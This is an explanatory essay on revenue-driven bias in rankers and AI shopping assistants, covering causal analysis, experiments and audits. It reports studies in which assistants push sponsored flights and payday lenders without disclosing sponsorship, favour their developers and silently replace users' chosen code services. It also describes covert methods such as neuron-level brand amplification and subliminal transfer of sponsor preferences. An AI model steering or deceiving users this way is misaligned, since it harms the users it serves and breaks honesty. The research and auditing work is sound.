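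A common mistake would be to estimate the effect of commission on reviews by comparing hotels that pay different rates. If hotels with dated rooms pay more and earn fewer reviews, the comparison might show one extra review per unit of commission when the true effect is two. The site would then subtract 10 reviews from the chain's total instead of 20, giving the chain a corrected score of 62.5 instead of 60.

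A booking site can avoid this mistake more easily than a lender, because it can vary its commission at random, while nobody can randomly assign people a race. The site could temporarily lower the commission for randomly chosen hotels and observe how their prices and reviews change. It can also randomise hotels' positions in the ranking. An outside auditor can't run either experiment. Hotels may also respond differently to a temporary discount than to a permanent one.

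### Effects that experiments cannot separate

Even perfect experiments cannot isolate some causal paths. Suppose promotion brings the chain more bookings, which bring more reviews and also pay for renovated rooms. To remove the influence of the extra reviews but keep that of the better rooms, the site would need to know how the chain would score with the renovation but with the reviews it would have had without promotion. No hotel can be both promoted and not promoted, so no experiment shows this combination directly.

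The difficulty arises whenever a legitimate and an illegitimate causal path share a segment and then split. This is common in systems that act repeatedly, because each action changes the situation for the next. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can generally identify their path-specific effects for only one time step. Simulations can go further because their designers know all the equations, but a booking site doesn't have equations for how its guests and hotels behave.

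When an effect cannot be identified, Nabi and Shpitser suggest that analysts measure the missing causes, put bounds on the effect, or limit a larger effect that includes the unfair path. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also describes a method that uses bounds. Limiting a larger effect works only if all the paths in it push in the same direction. In the hotel example, they don't. The price path offsets most of commission's unfair effect of 1, leaving a total effect of only 0.2 per unit, so a site that checked only the total would conclude that commission hardly mattered.

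### Disputes over which routes are legitimate

Causal analysis can measure the effect along a path, but not whether that path is fair. Nabi and Shpitser say that fairness depends on the setting, since a strength test may be a fair reason to hire fewer women for construction work but not for accounting. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), a newer version of their approach, likewise leaves domain experts to choose which paths are impermissible.

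A deployer might argue that the review route is legitimate, because a hotel with more reviews is a safer choice for guests however it got them. It might also argue that the price route is illegitimate, because a hotel should not lose its place over a cost the site imposed. If it won both arguments, it would remove the direct and price routes and keep the review route, and the chain would score 70 − 5 + 8 = 73. If the review and price routes were classified the opposite way, the chain would score 60. The independent scores 66 either way, so which hotel comes first depends only on how these two routes are classified.

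The deployer should therefore not make these choices alone. One reasonable rule is to ask whether guests would still care about a feature if they knew how the hotel had acquired it. They would care about a high price or a renovated room. They would probably discount reviews that a hotel owed to paid promotion, though perhaps not entirely, since a thousand honest reviews are more informative than fifty. This rule will not settle every case, but a regulator could apply it without relying on the deployer's account of what is fair.

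Hotels will also react to the site's decisions. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) studies such reactions using the law school data, assuming that students adjust their knowledge in response to a prediction. With a counterfactually fair predictor, the gap between students' later outcomes and those they would have had in another group stayed about as large as before. A fair score today does not by itself undo the advantages that hotels have already gained by paying commission, such as renovated rooms or a better-known name.

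### Purchases that create value and revenue together

A booking gives the guest a place to stay and the site a commission. If the site treated the booking itself as the protected variable, finding the guest a better hotel would not raise the ranker's score. With the independent as the default, every ranking would score 56 + 10 = 66. The site must therefore protect only commission income and leave the path from the booking to the quality of the stay unblocked.

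This is possible only if the site measures the two separately. A sales-value label of 200 combines what the guest wanted with what the site charged, and no causal graph can separate them without further data. Similarly, a customer may renew a subscription because they like the service or because cancelling it is difficult. Ratings after the stay, complaints and refunds can supply some of the information about user value. Without any such measure, blocking the path from revenue to ranking also blocks much of what the site knows about its guests.

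## Conversational assistants that are not told what earns money

When a chatbot recommends hotels, its answer depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The text includes the user's messages, any web pages the chatbot has fetched, and the system prompt, a set of instructions from the deployer that users normally don't see. There is usually no separate commission field to remove, so withholding revenue signals means keeping information about sponsors, commissions and ownership out of the text. A deployer that sells advertising can have a separate system choose the ads and place them next to the finished answer.

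Withholding revenue signals from an assistant does not change its model's weights. Training may already have given the model a preference for certain brands, and inspecting the model's inputs would not reveal it. The preference may not benefit the deployer, because many companies build their assistants on a model trained by another company, the developer. If a booking site's assistant favours the developer's products, the developer gains and the site may never notice. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

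An assistant that reads the web can also find revenue signals there, even if its system prompt contains none. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that browse and buy for users in a simulated store. When the store put products it preferred into labelled sponsored slots near the top of the search results, GPT-5.6-Sol-low chose the best product in 63.3 percent of purchases, down from 100 percent. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60.

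### Models that know about sponsors

Tests of models that are told what earns money provide a comparison for judging what withholding can achieve. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as booking assistants on a flight site. The system prompt named airlines whose tickets earned the site a commission, and suggested giving them priority without requiring it. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not distort the results. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a much cheaper unsponsored one.

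Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline without a sponsorship deal and asked to book. All the models sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average.

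A third experiment involved a user in financial trouble and a system prompt that promoted payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Its instructions were to recommend a lender only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, while the other nine models in this test did so at least 60 percent of the time.

The size of the commission mattered much less than the sponsorship itself. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, whereas raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. Deleting the commission amounts would probably change little in an assistant like this one if the sponsors' names and the request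 to favour them remained, although it removes the bias in a ranker that adds commission to its score.

Instructing an assistant to put customers first is not a reliable substitute for withholding revenue information. In the study by Wu and colleagues, most models favored sponsors less when given such an instruction, but many were still far from ignoring them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer.

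These experiments give a strong reason to remove sponsors from system prompts, since even a mild suggestion changed many models' recommendations. But the experiments simulated a booking site and did not measure how often live assistants receive such instructions.

### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could reduce sponsored recommendations by changing their prompts. They ran the flight experiment on ten models with freely downloadable weights and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, and the OpenAI models did so 53 percent of the time. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate fell to 1 percent for the downloadable models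 and zero for the OpenAI models.

The table was probably not the only reason, because the request also told the assistant to choose by price. Another request, which did not ask for a table, reduced the rate for the ten models to 2.4 percent. It asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and no discussion of sponsorship. Such requests work when users can state what they want as a simple rule and the better option is already among those given to the assistant. A family that wants "a nice hotel near the beach" can't state that as an equally simple rule.

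When the deployer instructed GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest, sponsored recommendations fell from 45 to 26 percent. They fell to zero when the user asked for a table.

The ten models still promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues did not try the comparison request with these loans. They argue that it wouldn't help because someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around. This seems likely for many borrowers, though a table of interest rates might deter some.

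The rates depend partly on how researchers classify the replies. When three models classified the same flight replies, they found sponsored recommendations in 47, 65 and 71 percent of them. With the comparison request, all three models found a rate below 2 percent, so that result is much more reliable than any single baseline figure.

### Preferences without sponsors

Models can favour particular companies even if nobody mentions a sponsor. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models to write and edit code for 30 kinds of task that need an outside service, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting. When the models chose the service themselves, they relied heavily on a few providers. DeepSeek-V2.5, for example, used Google's service in 98.6 percent of its speech recognition code.

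In about 2 percent of 571,057 responses to requests to edit existing code, the models also replaced services that users had already chosen. The study began when one of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix code that used a free tool for speech recognition, and Gemini rewrote the code to use Google's paid service instead. In a user study, 87 percent of participants did not notice such changes.

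The models chose providers more evenly when asked for several versions with different services, but the user then had five programs to read instead of one. Asking the models to be fair and objective did not make their choices more even. Explicitly telling them to keep the user's chosen service prevented many but not all of the replacements.

The study tested 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently. But it shows that a recommendation can favour a company even when the text contains no revenue signal.

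### Familiar names or self-interest

A language model's preference for Google's services may come from how often the name appears in its training text rather than from self-serving bias, even though Google benefits. The model first learns by predicting the next piece of text, so if most public code for speech recognition uses Google's service, the model will tend to use it too.

Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with market shares, which might roughly indicate what the training data contain. Amazon had 32 percent of the cloud market and Microsoft had 23 percent. The models used Amazon in more than 30 percent of their cloud hosting code but Microsoft in only 2 percent. Market share therefore does not explain the pattern, but it is a poor measure of training data because developers may publish far more code for one service than for another with similar sales. The researchers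 had no access to the training data.

Comparing models from different developers is more informative. DeepSeek earns nothing when its model chooses Google, so self-interest is unlikely to explain why the model's speech recognition code almost always uses Google. In 15 tasks for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer services, most models favoured Amazon, while Gemini favoured Google in eight. Gemini's preference suggests self-interest, but Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon. Google may have trained Gemini on more examples of its own services, deliberately or not, but Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause.

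Familiarity may matter mainly when an assistant has little else to base a recommendation on. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that well-known brands received almost all the recommendations when products were otherwise identical, but that this advantage disappeared when the products differed in quality. An assistant with good information about both might therefore recommend a better independent hotel over a familiar chain. The experiments could not separate the effect of a name's frequency from the effect of everything else a model had learned about the brand.

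Researchers can isolate self-interest by measuring how much more favourably a model describes its own developer than other models describe the same company. Suppose company A's model scores 0.60 for favourability when it discusses A and 0.50 when it discusses B, while B's model scores 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B. Both models describe A more favourably, by 0.10 and 0.05 respectively, so only the 0.05 difference between those gaps suggests partiality.

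Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested 21 models from seven companies for favouritism towards their developers. They gave the models 206 negative news stories about those companies, asked about them in 25 ways, and had other models score the answers. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant effect. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least.

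This is good evidence that some models treat their own developer more gently, and general familiarity with a company's name cannot explain it. It is weaker evidence about recommendations, because defending a company's reputation is different from selling its products. Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes. The company may have trained the behaviour deliberately. It may have produced the behaviour by accident, for example by training on employees' writing, which tends to be positive about the company. Or the model may have developed the tendency by itself because it can identify its developer.

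*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's identification with a particular name or company helps cause the favouritism. A system prompt that states who built the assistant is therefore a kind of ownership signal. Removing that line might reduce the bias, unless the model has also learned its identity in training.

The effect varies by model. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post that tagged one AI company, then asked how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percent higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its developer. GPT-5.5 showed no change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9 percent lower when the post tagged Google.

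### How revenue could reach the weights

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to give answers that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns a score r that predicts their choices. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a setting β limits how far the assistant can move from its starting point. At the optimum of the standard method, the odds between two answers become

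new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

Suppose the assistant at first recommends the chain and the independent hotel equally often, and raters prefer the answer with the chain 55 percent of the time. The raters might recognise the name, or the company's guidelines might favour answers that mention its partners. The difference in reward is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the new odds are 7.4 to 1, so the assistant recommends the chain 88 percent of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but even a slight preference in the ratings can become a strong one in the answers, and reading the system prompt would not reveal it.

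Wu and colleagues tested only prompts and left reward models for later research, so we cannot tell from their results how large this effect would be in practice.

Revenue could also influence an assistant through rewards for engagement, as it does when a video site optimises watch time. If an assistant shows an ad below each reply and training rewards long conversations, it will learn to give vaguer answers that lead to more questions, even though it never sees the ads. Reece (2026) reports in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT* that OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but doubts that a company can easily resist optimising for more ads once it earns money from them.

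A developer could also train a model directly to advertise. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes training a model on carefully chosen examples of well-placed ads to make it better at blending ads into its answers. The proposal includes disclaimers and labels for sponsored text. But a model trained this way might keep some of its promotional habits after the deployer removes the sponsors. This would need testing.

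Some methods can make a model promote a brand without a sponsor in the prompt or new weights. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the units inside a model that most increase the probability of a brand's name, then multiplying their activity while the model writes. Advertisers pay according to how many units the platform amplifies. This is a research proposal, not a live assistant, but it means that a prompt with no sponsor and unchanged weights don't prove that an answer is independent.

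### Subliminal learning

Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher favours certain hotels, the student can learn this preference from the teacher's recommendations. It may still learn the preference even if developers remove every text that mentions hotels.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to make GPT-4.1 nano love owls, then had it generate number sequences. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards, although neither its prompt nor its training data mentioned owls.

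The effect depends on the teacher and student having started from the same weights. When Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and a student from different model families, the student generally did not pick up the preference. This suggests that the numbers contain a pattern specific to one set of weights, rather than a message about owls that any reader could decode.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights and a small amount of training shifts the teacher's weights by d. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then change by approximately Jd, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce its squared difference from those outputs, its weights shift by

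s = ηJᵀJd

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To compare the directions of the two shifts, we multiply them together:

d · s = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher cannot move the student in the opposite direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the step d made the teacher recommend the chain more often, the student's step will, to a first approximation, do the same or have no effect. If the two models start with different weights, J differs between them and the argument fails.

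The calculation covers only small steps and does not predict how strong the inherited preference will be. Cloud and colleagues also studied traits such as favourite animals, not commercial preferences. Still, a commercial case could closely resemble the owl experiment. A company could prompt an old assistant to favour sponsors, use it to write mathematics exercises, and train a new assistant with the same base model on those exercises. The new assistant might favour the sponsors even though its prompt and training data never mention them. The company could reduce this risk by generating the exercises without the sponsor prompt, or with an assistant that has a different base model. A different base model would not stop the new assistant from copying recommendations that appear openly in the text.

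### What the companies promise

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid tier. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers. It says that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you" and that ads are labelled and visually separate. Chief executive Sam Altman also promised not to accept money to influence answers, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

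OpenAI says on a help page that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. If this is accurate, the chat model does not receive the advertisers' bids or instructions. But according to OpenAI, the ad system can use the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, while advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks.

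ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that it had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August 2026. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI expanded it to 31 European markets that month.

Other companies set different limits on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed their documentation in May. Google can show ads above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets within them. Perplexity, an AI search company, ranks its product listings by algorithm and does not let advertisers pay to appear among related products.

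*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter form of separation that still allows ads inside an answer. The model first writes a complete answer without ads. An auction then chooses among ads that advertisers submitted in advance, and the system inserts the chosen ads between passages without changing the answer's sentences or their order. An auditor with access to the system could delete the marked ads and check that the original answer remains. This check would rule out sponsored rewriting, but not a preference the model learned in training.

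Separation also leaves a path from the answer to the company's income. An answer about hotels gives the ad system a chance to show a hotel ad, while an answer about a nearby campsite may not. In a causal influence diagram, separation removes the information link from the ad to the answer but keeps the path answer → matching ad → advertising income. This path creates a control incentive only if advertising income is part of an optimisation target. OpenAI's promise to optimise for helpfulness would exclude income from the training target. However, OpenAI does not explain in the announcement which measures decide whether a new version of the chat model replaces the old one. A launch test that counted advertising income would bring the incentive back.

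### What outsiders can verify

Users can see whether ChatGPT's ads are labelled and where they appear, but not the system prompt, the raters' guidelines, the teacher models or the results of launch tests. One unbiased answer is weak evidence that an assistant is unbiased, because assistants' answers vary so much.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured this variation in September 2026 by asking ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. When they repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only about 18 percent of the products named in either answer appeared in both. This figure is somewhat too low because product names were inconsistent. Even so, a change in an answer after a company starts advertising could easily be due to chance.

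They also compared the public version of ChatGPT with OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models. When asked the same question at almost the same moment, the two shared only 12 percent of the websites they cited. The models may have differed, so the comparison does not show why. Still, tests through an API, including those by Finke and Casper and by Maier and colleagues, may not describe what consumers see.

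The companies usually test their assistants by measuring bookings. *TourMart* (2026), a study of travel assistants, points out that such a test cannot distinguish an assistant that finds better matches from one that steers travellers towards higher commissions. The study found no public measure of how a particular assistant's recommendations affect users' welfare.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that OpenAI must therefore accept independent audits and give researchers access to data. An audit limited to the advertising system could confirm that sponsors' names never reach the chat model. Auditors would need records of how OpenAI trained the model and chose it for launch to check whether revenue influenced the model's weights.

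## Testing whether the bias has gone

Suppose a booking site says it has removed commission from its ranking model. An auditor might check this by changing the chain hotel's commission from 20 to 10 in the site's database and repeating a search. A model without a commission field will always pass, because none of its inputs have changed. If it learned to infer each hotel's commission from its brand, it will still score the chain at 70 and the independent at 66, whatever number the auditor enters.

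The check can catch a leftover rule that reads the commission field after the model has scored the hotels, but it cannot show that the ranking is free of self-serving bias.

### Prediction, correlation and causation

An auditor could find that the model's data predict commission, that the ranking correlates with commission, or that commission causes hotels to rank higher. Only the third is self-serving bias, and none of these findings guarantees another.

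To test whether the ranker's inputs or internal representation reveal commission, the auditor uses a second model to predict commission from them and measures its R². A high R² shows that the ranker could favour hotels that pay more, but not that it does. A low R² is more reassuring if the second model is powerful, but it doesn't rule out favouritism in rules applied after the ranker.

The correlation between a hotel's rank and the commission it pays can mislead in both directions. If better hotels pay more, a ranking by user value alone will correlate with commission. But suppose that each extra unit of commission goes with one unit less of user value. A site that ranks by user value plus commission then gives high and low payers the same average score, so the correlation is zero, even though ranking by user value alone would put the low payers at the top.

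To test for causation, the auditor has to ask how a hotel would have ranked if it had paid a different commission for long enough for the difference to affect labels, training, model selection and reviews. The database check changes the commission but allows no time for these effects.

### Comparing items that look alike

An outsider can collect search results, record what shoppers see about each item, and estimate an equation such as

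position = b × own brand + effects of price, ratings, delivery and other features + error

Here "own brand" is 1 for the platform's own products and 0 for others. A negative b means the platform's products appear nearer the top than other products with the same recorded features. This is evidence of bias only if those features include everything else that affects the ranking and differs between the two groups.

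Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used this design on real searches. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded their searches for about six weeks in 2022. The data cover 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 positions higher than other products. The gap shrank to 3.8 positions after the researchers accounted for price, ratings, number of reviews, delivery, stock and how well the title matched the search. In the same comparison, sponsored products appeared about 6.6 positions higher than unsponsored ones.

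Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no significant advantage, so brand recognition alone probably does not explain the gap. But Farronato and colleagues could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and they acknowledge that these rates might justify the higher positions.

Adding more controls does not always improve the test. In the earlier example with several causal routes, each unit of commission brought a hotel two extra reviews, and each review was worth 0.25 points. A site that neutralises commission still gives the chain 5 points for the 20 extra reviews it gained by paying 10 more than the independent. An auditor who compares hotels with equal numbers of reviews will find no difference and conclude that the bias has gone. An auditor who ignores reviews will mistake the effect of reviews earned through good service for favouritism. The auditor could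 instead control for reviews per view, or for reviews from before the promotion began.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, avoid some of these problems by comparing each product with itself. Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, which chooses one as the default seller and changes its choice over time. The researchers checked whether a product became more visible in search when Amazon was the default seller. They followed 2,276 products on the German, French and British sites for 242 days from May 2020. They measured visibility using daily searches for a million keywords, giving more weight to popular keywords and to positions where people are likely to click.

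Before adjustment, best-selling products were 11 percent more visible in Germany, 22 percent in France and 39 percent in Britain when Amazon was the default seller. After adjustment for price, sales rank, reviews, ratings and fast delivery, Amazon had a significant advantage in only one of eight samples, French best-sellers, where it was 4.9 percent. Even without bias, eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

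The other results do not prove that the bias was zero. For the best-sellers in all three countries combined, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 4 percent disadvantage for Amazon to an 8 percent advantage, which rules out a large effect. The interval for batteries is much wider, from an 11 percent disadvantage to a 73 percent advantage, so a large advantage remains possible there.

In a second study, Jürgensmeier and Skiera compared Amazon Basics products with similar products that other sellers offered under their own labels. The Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 percent less visible, the opposite of what the company's critics would expect.

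Both studies control for sales rank, which is a weakness because visibility increases sales, so comparing products with equal sales can hide some of the favouritism. If Amazon Basics products also sell through advertisements and links outside the ordinary search results, they could have high sales with fairly low search visibility. Comparing a product with itself also misses any favouritism that stays with the product regardless of who sells it.

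Controlling for fast delivery raises a similar problem. Almost all of Amazon's own offers had fast delivery, compared with about 40 percent of other sellers' offers, and many sellers get it by paying Amazon to handle their orders. In the researchers' survey of 300 British shoppers, 58 percent said this delivery service influenced what they bought. So fast delivery is a legitimate ranking factor that also earns Amazon money.

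The American study had no sales data, so what looked like favouritism may have been popularity. The European study adjusted for sales, which may have hidden favouritism. The studies also cover different countries, years and kinds of product. Together they don't settle whether Amazon's search was biased.

Another option is to use one of the platform's own lists as the baseline. Dash and colleagues collected recommendations from the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. For backpacks, they had about 375,000 recommendations based on what customers viewed in the same session and 576,000 labelled as sponsored. They treated each set as a network, with links from each product to those recommended on its page, and measured how much the links favoured Amazon's brands. The sponsored network favoured these brands significantly more than the other network on all the measures.

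This comparison assumes that the unsponsored recommendations are unbiased. If Amazon had favoured its brands equally in both lists, the difference would have been zero. Sponsored recommendations also bring views and sales, which later influence the unsponsored ones. The study is good evidence that Amazon's brands got more exposure through sponsored recommendations, but it can't show that the unsponsored ones were neutral.

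### Comparing how equally ranked items perform

Suppose a site ranks hotels by user value plus commission. Among hotels with a score of 70, those that pay a commission of 20 have a user value of 50, and those that pay 10 have a user value of 60. They appear in similar positions, but guests will book the higher-paying hotels less often. Fewer bookings for higher-paying hotels at the same position can therefore reveal favouritism, even if the auditor doesn't know what makes a hotel attractive.

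Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, develop this outcome test from a model in which a platform ranks items by

index = a × ln(price) + b × appeal + ψ × favoured

Appeal is how attractive an item is to buyers regardless of its position, and "favoured" is 1 for items that the platform may prefer and 0 for others. Items in the same position have about the same index. If a favoured item and another item in the same position also have the same price, the favoured one must have ψ/b less appeal. The auditor cannot observe appeal directly, but in this model, the difference in log sales between items in the same position equals their difference in appeal. The auditor therefore compares the log sales of favoured and other items at each position, after adjusting for price.

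Reimers and Waldfogel simulated platforms with known amounts of bias. Each platform knew something about product quality that the researcher did not, and this hidden quality could be related to ownership. The outcome test gave the right answer about 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes were failures to detect small biases. Comparing similar-looking products gave the right answer 78 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of the time when there was no bias. These results favour the outcome test, but the simulations met the test's main assumptions.

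The two methods can disagree on real data too:

| Data and group | Similar-looking items | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books, Kindle Daily Deals, 2022 | Favoured by 5.2 positions | Favoured by 42.9 positions |
| Chain hotels, Expedia, 2013 | Disfavoured by 0.7 positions | Disfavoured by 2.1 positions |
| Songs from major labels, Spotify, 2017 | Favoured by 1.2 positions | Disfavoured by 4.2 positions |

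The Kindle data cover 3,738 listings on 76 daily pages of about 50 discounted books each. Amazon's books had an average position of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for other publishers' books, but sold about half as many copies as others in the same position. In a fuller model of buyers and rankings, the estimated bias was 23.6 positions, and the biased order reduced buyers' benefit from the page by an estimated 3.3 percent. However, the researchers inferred sales from Amazon's sales ranks, which may not count borrowed books accurately. Nearly all of Amazon's own titles were available to borrow, so undercounting loans could make the bias look larger than it was.

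Major-label songs attracted 44 percent more streams than other songs in the same positions on Spotify's playlists, which suggests that Spotify ranked them too low. Observers had suspected that the playlists favoured these songs, because the major labels own substantial stakes in Spotify. Expedia's result illustrates the method rather than self-interest, because Expedia owned no hotels.

The outcome test assumes that position affects the sales of both groups equally. Greminger's analysis of Expedia searches suggests that this assumption can fail, because cheap hotels gained more clicks from a better position than expensive ones did. Past promotion can also distort the result. If the extra reviews the chain gained from it persuade more guests to book, the chain may sell as well as its neighbours even though the site ranks it too high. Satisfaction after the stay would be a better outcome to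 measure than bookings.

Reimers and Waldfogel also define bias more narrowly than as any departure from ranking by user value. They count a ranking as unbiased if it gives the best possible combination of benefits to buyers and sellers. If all hotels pay the same commission rate, a site can rank them to maximize its commission income and still be unbiased by this definition, even though guests see more expensive rooms first.

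Withholding revenue signals also makes the outcome test harder to interpret. Suppose chain hotels are less reliable than others, and only their brand or commission reveals this. A model with neither feature will rank them too high, so they will perform worse than the hotels ranked near them, just as they would if the site favoured them for their commission. The test can therefore show that a group is misranked, but not whether revenue is the cause.

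Under the definition in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026), a platform may consider who owns a product when ranking it, but only to predict accurately what shoppers will do at each position. A shop could rank its own product higher because buyers trust its delivery, but not because the shop earns more from the sale.

Users without access to sales data can test for bias by pooling their experiences. In *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations*, Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues (2015) propose that participants record whether each recommendation suited them. Average satisfaction is a poor test, because an unbiased recommender that is still learning people's tastes also makes mistakes. But those mistakes are usually spread over many items, while hidden advertising produces bad recommendations for the same few. If 100 people receive 200 bad recommendations, hidden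 advertising is a more likely explanation when these involve only 10 hotels than when they involve 180.

The method counts how many participants found each item unsuitable, adds up the largest counts and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Krishnasamy and colleagues prove that it works with high probability when enough people take part and the recommender's honest errors are independent across users. An honest recommender that overrates the same popular hotel for everyone could set off a false alarm. The method would also miss sponsored items that suit most users.

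### Following rankings when something changes

Auditors can learn more from a change in commission or ownership than from rankings at a single point in time. Suppose some hotels start paying a higher commission and move from position 30 to 18 on average, while similar hotels with unchanged commissions move from 30 to 27. The estimated effect of the higher commission is 12 − 3 = 9 positions. Permanent differences in quality between the groups cancel out, but the estimate assumes that both groups would have moved by the same amount if commissions had not changed. A hotel that renovates its rooms when it raises its commission would break this assumption.

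A model that lacks commission data may respond to a change in commission only after it has been retrained on new labels. An auditor who checks a week after the change could therefore find nothing, even if the hotel moves up the rankings three months later.

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, examined whether Amazon's search rankings changed as regulatory pressure increased. He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites from June 2023 to March 2024 and collected more than eight million listings. At first, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 positions higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and delivery. This advantage fell to about 20 positions in October 2023, after the European Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper on 6 September and the FTC sued the company later that month.

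The positions of other major brands stayed roughly constant, so a general change to the algorithm is unlikely to explain the drop. Amazon was also withdrawing some of its own brands at the time, but Waldfogel found that even those still on sale became about 8 percentage points less likely to appear in the first three pages of results. Only about a quarter of the drop came from lower positions for products that stayed in the results, so an audit that followed only those products would have missed most of it.

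In March 2024, Amazon stated that its ranking models "do not differentiate" between its own products and other companies'. Waldfogel argues that if this was true by then, the earlier, more favourable rankings imply that Amazon had favoured itself. The sudden drop is strong evidence that Amazon changed how it treated its brands, but it doesn't show which ranking was right. Waldfogel notes that shoppers could be worse off if Amazon's products had deserved their earlier positions. The same drop occurred in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, so we can't attribute it to any one regulator.

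Hunold and colleagues studied a promise that resembles withholding. Booking sites used to have contract clauses that forbade hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. When European competition authorities restricted these clauses in 2015, Booking.com promised that its ranking algorithm would not "take into account directly" whether a hotel complied with them. The researchers followed more than 18,000 hotels in 250 cities from July 2016 to January 2017, comparing each hotel's position on Booking.com and Expedia with its prices on other sites.

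For a given price on the booking site, a hotel ranked worse when it charged less on its own website or on the rival booking site. The pattern held on both booking sites and was stronger for price differences of about 10 percent or more. It also held when Hunold and colleagues compared each hotel with itself over time, so permanent differences in quality don't explain it. If hotels had instead cut their prices elsewhere because they ranked badly, the poor rankings should have come before the cuts, but the researchers found no systematic pattern of this kind.

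The result does not prove that Booking.com broke its promise. Some guests who find a lower price elsewhere will book there, which reduces the hotel's booking rate on Booking.com. A model that predicts bookings would then rank the hotel lower, even if the other price was not one of its inputs. The researchers adjusted for the recent bookings that the sites displayed, but this is only a rough measure of how likely guests are to book. A site can therefore keep a promise not to use a piece of data directly and still produce rankings that depend on what the data measures.

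### Randomising commissions or models

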